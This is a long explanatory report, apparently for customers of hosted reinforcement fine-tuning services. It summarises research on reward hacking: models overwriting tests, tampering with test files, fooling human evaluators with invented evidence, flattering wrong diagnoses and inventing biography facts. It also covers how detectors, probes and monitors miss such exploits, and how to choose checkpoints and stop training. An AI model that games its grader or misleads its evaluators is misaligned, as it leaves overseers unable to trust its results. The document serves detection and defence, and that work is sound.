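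In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments.

In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. This setup is close to hosted RFT with a code grader. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

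Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but evaluators approved more of them. The last column covers questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' overall error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
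| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Less effort by the students doesn't explain the programming result, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on testing, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easier to find.

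On the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong answers fooled people far less often. A better grader may therefore also make wrong answers easier for readers to catch.

A later attempt to reproduce part of the study casts serious doubt on the reading results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Training under these conditions could make the model's answers more convincing but couldn't teach it to answer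 correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story and made other changes, including using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they reintroduced the missing-story faults and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original pattern.

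In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defended their design by arguing that popular training software often cuts off long text, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check long documents. This fairly describes some real projects, but the original paper presented the result as a product of standard training and didn't mention either limit.

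The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun the experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The increase in the ten evaluators' error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Nobody in this exchange repeated the tests with human readers, so the size of the effect on people remains uncertain.

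The faulty reading experiment is still a useful warning for customers. A customer who left the policy out of both the model's prompt and the judge's instructions would recreate the experiment's conditions, and training would strongly encourage the model to make things up convincingly.

The critique also shows the value of looking at answers together. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. A simple count revealed this pattern, which a person judging one well-argued answer could not have noticed.

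If the programming figures are roughly right, readers recognize about 52% of wrong answers from a trained model. At that rate, someone who reads 59 outputs has a 79% chance of catching an exploit that appears in 5% of them, the same chance as someone who reads 30 and never misses one. A customer's own experts may do much better if they have more time and the source documents, and if they try harder tests than the first two or three they think of.

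Customers can estimate the reader's catch rate, r, by mixing ten known-bad answers from their grader tests into the stack before the blind reading. If the reader catches six, r is about 0.6, and a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 5% of answers takes 99 readings instead of 59. Ten answers give only a rough estimate (the 95% interval here is 0.31 to 0.83), and they test only for exploits the customer already knows about. Even so, a reader who misses most of the planted answers needs better source material or more time before reading anything else.

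## Controlled experiments on how exploitation emerges and is detected

Someone reviewing a customer's outputs cannot know how many exploits they contain. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a loophole in a grader, training a model against it, and counting the exploits with a second check that does not affect the reward.

### One loophole on every problem

*Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research programme, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. In the prompt, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that the grader would accept an answer that passed a run_tests() the model had written itself.

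Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. With 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps. In every run without countermeasures, the exploit became the model's main behavior within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model's answers to 79% of evaluation problems passed only the tests it had written itself. It solved another 14% correctly but still overwrote the tests. A model trained without the loophole had an exploitation rate of about zero.

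Late in some runs, the exploit also displaced real solutions, as correct answers became rarer and answers that passed only the model's own tests became more common. When the researchers penalized exploits using exact labels, the model solved at least as many problems as the one trained without the loophole, so the loophole, rather than the difficulty of the task, had limited its performance.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended the training to 400 steps and repeated it ten times. The model exploited the loophole in all ten runs. They also built two tasks that look more like a typical customer's rubric. In one, a patient asks a medical question and suggests a diagnosis. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with the physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The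 model learned to go along with wrong suggestions. The other task rewarded biographies for detail as well as accuracy, and the model invented facts. Both exploits came from partial credit, as OpenAI's padded diagnoses did.

A model that exploits its grader can still score higher than it did before training. Wang and colleagues added bonuses for irrelevant features to a health-advice grader. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4. Models trained with a bonus scored 36.1 when it rewarded self-praise, 44.4 when it rewarded certain words, and 43.2 when it rewarded blessing phrases. A customer who compared the last two models only with the untrained one would see a small improvement and might not suspect an exploit.

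### When models fail to find the loophole

For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own faulty grader, with a secure grader for comparison. The easiest exploit was to put a particular string in a comment, and the harder ones included altering the test inputs. The prompts contained hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

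EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the training in many ways. The models learned to exploit the grader very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the run EleutherAI shows, the gap between the faulty and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that gap overstates exploitation, because many apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the task, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

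The experimental design probably explains part of the difference from the LeetCode result. Overwriting run_tests() works on every problem, so each success reinforces an exploit the model can use on all the others. With 26 exploit types, each one covers about 29 problems on average, and the model has to find them separately unless it generalizes from one type to another. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't generalize this way.

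A follow-up supports that suspicion. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. These are the two open models that Bedrock offers for RFT. The comparison is a reason to watch GPT-OSS more closely, though it doesn't show how either model behaves under Bedrock's training.

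*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the answer and one for the test, and the model could rewrite both. Only two of eight models learned to exploit this access over five passes of reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 answers written by o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. All of these answers had passed the test, but 1.2% had passed only because o4-mini tampered with the files. Several of the models began exploiting within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an exploitation rate of 96%, and its true success rate collapsed. When the researchers removed the tampered answers before fine-tuning, the same model's exploitation rate stayed near zero and it solved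 about 78% of the puzzles.

This matters for hosted customers because AWS directs those whose models score 0% to start with supervised fine-tuning. Customers who generate the example answers with a stronger model, and keep whatever the grader passes, could teach their own model the exploit before RFT begins. An independent scorer should check those examples. Also, o4-mini, the model that OpenAI and Azure customers train, did the tampering without being prompted to.

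### What makes exploitation start sooner

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judging model's weaknesses a model in training will exploit first. The weaknesses were 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

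The model almost never wrote such answers on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 samples, and without help no exploit took hold. So the researchers first fine-tuned the model to produce each kind at a chosen rate. They predicted that the first exploit to spread would be the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

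Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only six. In ten further runs with predictions recorded beforehand, exposure correctly predicted the pattern nine times.

Suppose a run samples 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 accepted answers per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. A customer who ranked faults only by how often they fool the judge would repair the second one first, even though the first has the greater exposure. Both shares can be measured before training, and Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 sampled answers per starting model to measure how often each pattern appeared.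 Repairing one fault may not delay exploitation for long. When they blocked the first pattern to take hold in a run, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

The ranking seems more likely to apply to other setups than the exact numbers. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but the LeetCode exploit started at 0.23 at most and still took over every time. The two experiments used different tasks and training settings, so a customer shouldn't treat 1.92 as a safety limit.

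Hard prompts make exploitation more likely. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploits became established only on problems that the model usually failed. The judge accepted about a fifth of the answers to those problems, so an accepted exploit scored well above its group's average and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. Wong and colleagues found the same tendency in the LeetCode task. Every unmonitored run exploited the loophole when the starting success rate was 20%. When the problems were easier and the starting rate was 49%, the share of runs that did so fell to 60%, and exploitation began about 70 steps later on average.

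Customers may not benefit from putting easy prompts first. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared training recipes across 325 runs of two small Qwen3 models, and exploitation started earlier with an easy-first order than with many alternatives. One possible reason is that this order concentrates hard prompts late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Sampling more answers per prompt also made exploitation start earlier.

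Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting exploit rate didn't reliably mean the exploit took over earlier. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result, because they compared patterns within one run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and settings. The timing also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical takeover step in five more, the estimate was off by 24% on average. A single clean pilot run is therefore weak evidence about when, or whether, an exploit will take over the full run.

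### How well models find exploits in outputs

The error rates that matter for a detector are the share of exploits it misses and the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. Published results for models that detect exploits by reading outputs range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested seven judging models on 308 solutions written by coding agents, including 12 confirmed exploits. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. These results are limited evidence, because the paper's percentages imply that only about four of the exploits were on those problems. People also reviewed mainly the solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so an exploit that every detector missed would probably not have been counted.

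Hidden tests were less accurate at detecting exploitation. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly. Three shortcuts by Claude Code passed all the hidden tests because the test cases were too narrow.

*BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the transcript of an agent's work and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had exploited the grader. The model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but not necessarily whether the attempt affected the score. Determining that requires the grader's code and a record of what the grader checked. Customers of hosted fine-tuning services write the grader themselves, so they can give both to the detector, which seems an easy improvement.

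Comparing answers also helps detection. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors on 517 synthetic coding transcripts, of which 249 were honest and the rest covered 54 types of exploit. GPT-5.2's macro F1, which combines misses and false alarms for both honest and exploiting transcripts, was 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. Random guessing would score about 50% on this mix, so the single-transcript result is very poor and the group result is only moderately good.

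The models unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the honest transcripts, so false alarms weren't the main problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the exploits. Reading transcripts in groups worked better when most of the group was honest. If an exploit has already spread through a customer's outputs, it makes sense to mix in answers from the model before fine-tuning so that the detector can compare the two.

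The same idea works across training steps. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a log of prompts, answers, scores and step numbers, compares early answers with late ones, and writes its own analysis code. It found the exploit in all six of their exploited runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average, although it was 82 steps late on one run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also flagged all six but dated the start less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which judged the model's reasoning at fixed steps without comparing one step with another, missed three of the six. The comparison didn't measure false alarms on healthy runs, because every run contained an exploit.

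### Reasoning and internal activity

A model's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much of that reasoning the model needs. The method cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and scores each answer with the training grader. A model that relies on a loophole can often earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while an honest one usually needs most of it. The starting model's average sets the threshold for suspicion.

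The cut-off test was tried on a small Qwen model whose prompts leaked the answer, in one case disguised as a problem number. On mathematics, the test reached an F1 score near 1.0, against about 0.7 for a larger model reading the full reasoning. On code, the test scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The test would probably do worse on an exploit that takes as much work as the real task.

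Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, don't depend on what the model writes, but they do depend on their training examples. In the biography task, Wong and colleagues' probe caught 68% of the exploits in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Judging models can lose accuracy in the same way. In *Steering RL Training*, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exploits with 67% accuracy on a held-out set and about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85 to 95% of exploits, so it must have flagged many honest answers.

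Training on a detector's verdict can make exploitation harder to detect, so it is safer to keep at least one detector out of the reward.

### What a hosted customer can use

| Method | What it needs | Available without weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging model reads single outputs | Saved answers, preferably with the grader's code | Yes |
| Judging model compares groups | Several answers, including some from the untrained model | Yes |
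| Agent reads the training log | Answers and scores from many steps | Yes, if the service or the customer's grader records them |
| Hidden tests or a second scorer | A separate measure of success | Yes |
| Cutting reasoning short | Visible reasoning, and a way to make the model answer from part of it | Only on some open models; not on o4-mini |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | No |

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) shows why the last row is unavailable to most customers. Its detector records activity in several layers of the model for every token. To do that, a customer would need to run the trained model on their own hardware, which is possible only if they can export the weights.

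Even a poor detector can be worth running if a person reads what it flags. In the earlier example of a log with 100 exploits among 10,000 answers, suppose a detector catches 60% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Only about one in nine flagged answers is an exploit (60 exploits against 495 honest answers), but reading 30 of them gives a 97% chance of finding at least one exploit, compared with 26% for 30 answers chosen at random from the log. If the detector catches only 30% of exploits, the chance is about 83%.

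EleutherAI also suggests testing "canaries", which are easy-to-exploit problems placed in an evaluation set. The security questionnaire could include a few questions that the policy doesn't address, so that the only right label is "needs review". If confident answers to those questions became more common from one checkpoint to the next, the customer would know to look closer. Canaries don't require access to the model's internals, but EleutherAI lists them as something to investigate, so it is unknown how often they would catch exploitation.

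### Do planted loopholes predict accidental ones?

Models exploit loopholes that nobody planted. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents in training retrieved fixes from a project's version history and copied working code from leftover build files. The team removed these files and isolated the protected tests. An agent trained on old support tickets could find a similar shortcut if the ticket system still held the original resolutions.

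Experiments with planted loopholes are a poor guide to how often models exploit graders, because researchers want a loophole that models will find. EleutherAI changed models when its first ones mostly failed to find the loophole. Most of the experiments above also used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, often on code or mathematics, where an exact check can distinguish an exploit from a solution.

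It isn't obvious whether stronger models are more at risk. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven recent agents took planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks in 57% of runs, without any training on those tasks. Rates ranged from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for Claude Opus. A model that already takes shortcuts that often gives reinforcement learning many instances to reinforce. But a stronger model also solves more problems honestly, so an exploit should give it less of an advantage. Gabor and colleagues found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models exploited their coding tasks less.

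Hosted jobs can also be much shorter. The LeetCode exploit took over after about 20,000 to 26,000 sampled answers. A Nova job with 200 prompts, four answers per prompt and two passes samples only 1,600 answers. At a starting rate of 0.09%, the exploit would appear once or twice in that job, which may well be too few times for it to spread. A SageMaker job with the default 1,024 answers per step reaches 20,000 in about 20 steps. A more common exploit, such as a vague sentence that appears in a tenth of all answers, could spread in either job.

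For most customers, the detectors will probably make more errors than they did in these experiments. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests, models were much better at naming mechanical exploits, such as edited tests, than ones that depend on meaning, such as manipulating style or using leaked information. Padding, vagueness and invented policy details also depend on meaning. A customer can get a more relevant estimate by running the detector on the known-bad answers from the grader tests, mixed with honest ones. The drop from 68% to 30% in the biography task suggests treating the result as the best performance to expect, and repeating the test with any new exploit that a reader finds during training.

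## Choosing a checkpoint and stopping early

When a reader or a detector finds an exploit, the customer has to decide which saved copy of the model to use, if any, and whether to keep training. The options depend on which checkpoints the service has kept.

### What each service saves and when it stops

OpenAI saved a checkpoint at each validation step and kept the three with the highest validation reward. Pausing a job created an extra snapshot, which customers could test after it passed OpenAI's safety screening.

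Azure pauses an RFT job when training and grading have cost $5,000. According to Microsoft, the customer can then deploy the most recent checkpoint or resume the job with no further cost limit. The cap is based on spending, so a job could pass its best point long before reaching it. Customers can also pause a job themselves. Pausing stops the billing (Muralidharan, 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*), so a customer who suspects an exploit can take a few days to read outputs. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says the three most recent checkpoints are available to deploy after a job finishes, but it describes supervised fine-tuning, and RFT jobs may differ.

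Bedrock stops training by default when validation metrics level off. AWS evaluates the model at least once per pass through the data and at least every ten steps, unless the customer sets another interval. Customers can limit the number of passes, but AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* doesn't list a setting to turn off early stopping. For open-weight models, customers can list the checkpoints and send prompts to each one, as AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* explains. They can't resume a cancelled job, so they should test a checkpoint before cancelling. The AWS guide to Nova jobs on Bedrock offers graphs for finding the best stopping point but doesn't mention a list of checkpoints.

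Nova recipes on SageMaker save checkpoints at an interval the customer chooses. AWS's sample recipe saves every five steps but trains for only two, so a customer who copied it unchanged would get only the final checkpoint.

Fireworks's training recipes save a run's full state at regular intervals only if the customer asks for it. The full state includes the optimizer state, the running averages that determine the size of each update. Fireworks AI's *RFT parameters reference* warns that a run resumed without the optimizer state may be less stable.

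### Choosing by the grader's own score

If exploitation grows during training and keeps raising the reward, the checkpoints with the highest reward will also exploit the grader the most. In an invented example, an untrained model has a validation reward of 0.50 and succeeds on 45% of an independent evaluation. The customer trains it for 100 steps and saves five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Step | Validation reward | Independent success |
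|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.58 | 52% |
| 2 | 40 | 0.66 | 58% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.73 | 63% |
| 4 | 80 | 0.80 | 57% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.86 | 48% |

Three ways of choosing give two different models:

- **Highest validation reward** selects checkpoint 5, which succeeds 48% of the time.
- **Stopping when validation reward levels off** also ends with checkpoint 5, because the reward never levels off.
- **Highest independent score** selects checkpoint 3, which succeeds 63% of the time.

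A customer who compared only the untrained model with checkpoint 5 would see a 3-point gain and might be satisfied, without knowing that the model had gained 18 points and then lost 15 during training.

Running the job longer could make the plateau rule's choice worse. Suppose that by step 140 the exploit has spread to nearly every answer, the reward has leveled off at 0.90, and independent success has fallen to 42%. The plateau rule would stop the job there and select a model worse than the untrained one.

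At step 100, OpenAI's retention rule would keep checkpoints 3, 4 and 5, so the best model, checkpoint 3, would still be available. But if validation reward reached 0.88 at step 120, checkpoint 3 would have the lowest reward of the four and the service would discard it, leaving checkpoint 4, at 57%, as the best model. Keeping the three most recent checkpoints would have the same result. Customers therefore need to run the independent evaluation during training, or pause early enough to preserve a good checkpoint.

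Following an older guide from Fireworks AI would extend a run like this one, because it suggests adding one or two passes if reward is still climbing steadily near the end. AWS gives SageMaker customers four reasons to stop: the model has met its target, rewards have levelled off, validation performance has fallen, or the budget has run out. In this example, the first reason would help only if the target were an independent score. Kortix's *Fine-Tuning on Azure AI Foundry*, a copy of Microsoft's skill, tells customers to evaluate checkpoints instead of blindly deploying the final one. This is sound advice as long as the evaluation doesn't use the training grader.

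### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Choosing by an independent score has a smaller problem. The top checkpoint's score will usually overstate how good it is, because that checkpoint is more likely than the others to have scored well by luck.

Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and each truly succeeds 60% of the time. If the customer tests each on a separate set of 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The highest of five such scores is, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value:

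1.16 × 4.9 ≈ 5.7 points

The customer would typically report a success rate of almost 66% for a model that succeeds 60% of the time. With 20 checkpoints, the average overstatement rises to about 9 points. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts helps, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If half of the variance is shared, the overstatement from picking the best of five checkpoints falls to about 4 points. The difficulty of the shared prompts still affects how far the highest score is from the true success rate in any one test.

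This bias also makes the comparison with the untrained model unfair, since the customer didn't pick that model's score as the best of five. The customer can avoid this by keeping a final test set that isn't used for training, repairing the grader or choosing the checkpoint. A customer with 600 labelled prompts might use 400 to choose a checkpoint, then run the chosen model and the untrained one on the other 200.

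The final set can be used only once for this purpose. If the result is disappointing and the customer tries checkpoint 2, they are now using the 200 prompts to choose a checkpoint. A customer who expects to repair the grader and train again should hold back a second set from the start.

Luck also affects which three checkpoints OpenAI keeps. If the validation set is as small as the one in OpenAI's sample log record, a single answer could change the selection.

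### A stopping rule from theory

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training, which the overoptimization curves described earlier don't provide. The rule stops training before true quality can fall, provided the customer can say how wrong the grader might be. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimize for it.

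The derivation is geometric. Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy, or way of acting, as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. The average training reward and the average true reward each rise steadily in their own direction through this solid, and the angle θ between the two directions measures how wrong the training reward is.

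The policy starts inside the solid, and training moves it in the direction of the training reward. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't go further in that direction, so it moves along the face instead. The new direction still raises the training reward, but more slowly, and it may lower the true reward.

Let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the training reward's direction. The gain in training reward per unit of movement is then cos φ times the largest gain possible. A true reward that lies up to θ away could be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

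gain per unit of movement / largest possible gain per unit < sin θ

If the training reward could be wrong by up to 30 degrees, training should stop when the gain per unit of movement drops below half of its maximum. The threshold is about 17% of the maximum for an error of up to 10 degrees and about 87% for up to 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, where they knew the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule also lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the others would keep rising.

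The researchers generated the rewards at random, so the 19.3% isn't an estimate for hosted jobs. The rule also can't be used on a hosted language model, because nobody can list every situation the model might meet and few customers could set a reliable limit on θ. If they set the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of true reward, but a customer could use those judgements to compare checkpoints directly.

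The rule does suggest using a training chart to compare further gains in reward with how much more the model has changed. Fireworks's `ref_kld` metric measures KL divergence from the base model. If it climbs quickly while reward barely rises, the model is changing a lot for little gain, and it makes sense to pause and read outputs. Fireworks also says that a sudden large jump in this metric may indicate reward hacking.

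### How stopping rules perform in tests

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler rule, which stops a job when the independent score falls at two evaluations in a row, then keeps the checkpoint with the best score. They simulated a shared training service in which 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs peaked and then declined, and the other 40% kept improving. The table compares the rule with two alternatives.

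| Stopping rule | Declining jobs it stopped | Healthy jobs it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in independent score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Training loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimizes, levelled off at similar times in declining and healthy jobs, so it was a poor way to distinguish them. This isn't a direct test of Bedrock's rule, which uses validation metrics instead of training loss.

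The results for the two-fall rule are probably too optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues generated the score curves themselves and gave healthy jobs scores that kept rising. A real model's score often levels off, and then chance alone can produce two falls in a row. Three scores from an unchanged model have a one-in-six chance of arriving in falling order. The chance of at least one such run is about 52% over six evaluations and about 77% over ten. Stopping a model that has truly levelled off does little harm, since the best checkpoint survives, but the rule can also stop a model during a temporary lull. A customer can reduce this risk by testing on more prompts and by pausing the job instead of cancelling it.

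Waiting for two falls also takes time. With the rule, jobs still spent 26.9% of their computing time training past their peak, compared with 34.5% without it. Early stopping saved 24% of the planned computing time when the simulated service evaluated jobs after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when it evaluated them only after every 30%.

Two papers also support stopping before the reward reaches its maximum. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 judged the resulting model substantially better than one trained without the detector, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper suggests that the penalty kept the model too close to its starting point, whereas early stopping let it change freely until hacking was detected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking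 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in best-of-n sampling with a flawed scoring model, quality similarly peaks and then falls as n increases. Customers who use their grader to pick among several answers in production should therefore also choose n using a measure independent of the grader.

The right stopping point depends on the grader as well as the task. If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped their stronger-judge run at the step where the weak-judge run peaked, they would have lost part of its gain.

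Customers also need enough checkpoints to see a decline begin. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes a convenient way to choose which ones to test. Starting from the earliest, the researchers picked the next checkpoint whose reward was at least 0.05 higher than the last pick's, and they always included the one with the highest reward. This puts more tests where the reward is changing quickly. They saved checkpoints every 10 steps on one task but every 2 steps on another, because models converged more suddenly on some tasks. Customers should add a few checkpoints from any long stretch where the reward is flat, since true quality can still fall there.

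### When to roll back and when to retrain

Rolling back means deploying an earlier checkpoint. It is reasonable when that checkpoint clearly beats the untrained model on the final test set and a blind reading of its answers finds no serious exploit. In the five-checkpoint example, checkpoint 3 could meet both conditions. Rolling back costs almost nothing, and it may be the only option for a customer whose service no longer trains the model.

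An early checkpoint reflects only what the model learned from the faulty grader before exploitation became dominant. Fixing the grader and retraining may therefore produce a better model than any checkpoint from the original run.

Repairing the grader and retraining from the base model is better when no checkpoint clearly beats the base model, when the exploit appears in even the earliest checkpoints, or when the customer needs more improvement than the best checkpoint offers. Before retraining, the customer should add the exploit to the grader's test set and measure a new baseline with the repaired grader.

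Continuing from the exploited checkpoint with the repaired grader may save money, but one problem is that the model may rarely write an honest answer any more. Suppose 95% of its answers use the exploit and the repaired grader gives them all 0. In a group of eight answers, all eight will be exploits 66% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from those groups. The other groups contain at least one honest answer, which would be strongly reinforced if it scored well, so the model could recover. If 99.9% of answers use the exploit, fewer than 1% of groups contain an honest answer, and recovery could be very slow.

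Recovery can also be temporary. *NOVER* (2025) describes models that learned to exploit an imperfect reward, some by writing long, garbled reasoning and others by writing almost none. After the researchers gave invalid answers zero reward and added an efficiency reward, training could partly recover on its own, but the cycle of failure and recovery occasionally repeated. This happened within single runs, so it is only indirect evidence about restarting from a checkpoint with a repaired grader.

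The model may also keep habits that help it find the next exploit. Lyu and colleagues found that when they blocked one exploit, another soon took hold. A model that has learned to pad its answers might start padding them in a way that a stricter grader doesn't recognize. As a precaution, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models from before this kind of training became standard, because earlier reinforcement learning could affect or hide the exploitation it set out to measure. The same precaution applies to a customer testing whether a repaired grader works. If the exploit reappears after a restart from the old checkpoint, the customer can't easily tell whether the new grader still rewards it or the model hasn't unlearned it.

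Retraining from the base model removes only the behavior learned during the customer's own fine-tuning job. The provider's model may already take shortcuts, as o4-mini did when it tampered with the puzzle files in *Countdown-Code*.

Fireworks recommends a middle option, repairing the grader and continuing from the last good checkpoint. This can save much of the cost of a full run, but the checkpoint has to predate the exploit's spread. A small sample can't confirm that, because a checkpoint where the exploit appears in only 1% of answers may look clean to a reader. If the repaired grader still rewards some version of the exploit, the new run will reach it sooner than a run started from scratch.

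Customers should also check which model a restarted job begins from. Resuming a paused job on OpenAI or Azure continues from its latest checkpoint. With Fireworks's recipes, rerunning a job with the same log path automatically resumes from the last saved checkpoint, according to Fireworks AI's *Checkpoints and Resume*. A customer who repaired the grader but left the path unchanged could therefore keep training the model that learned to exploit the old grader, while believing the run had started from scratch.
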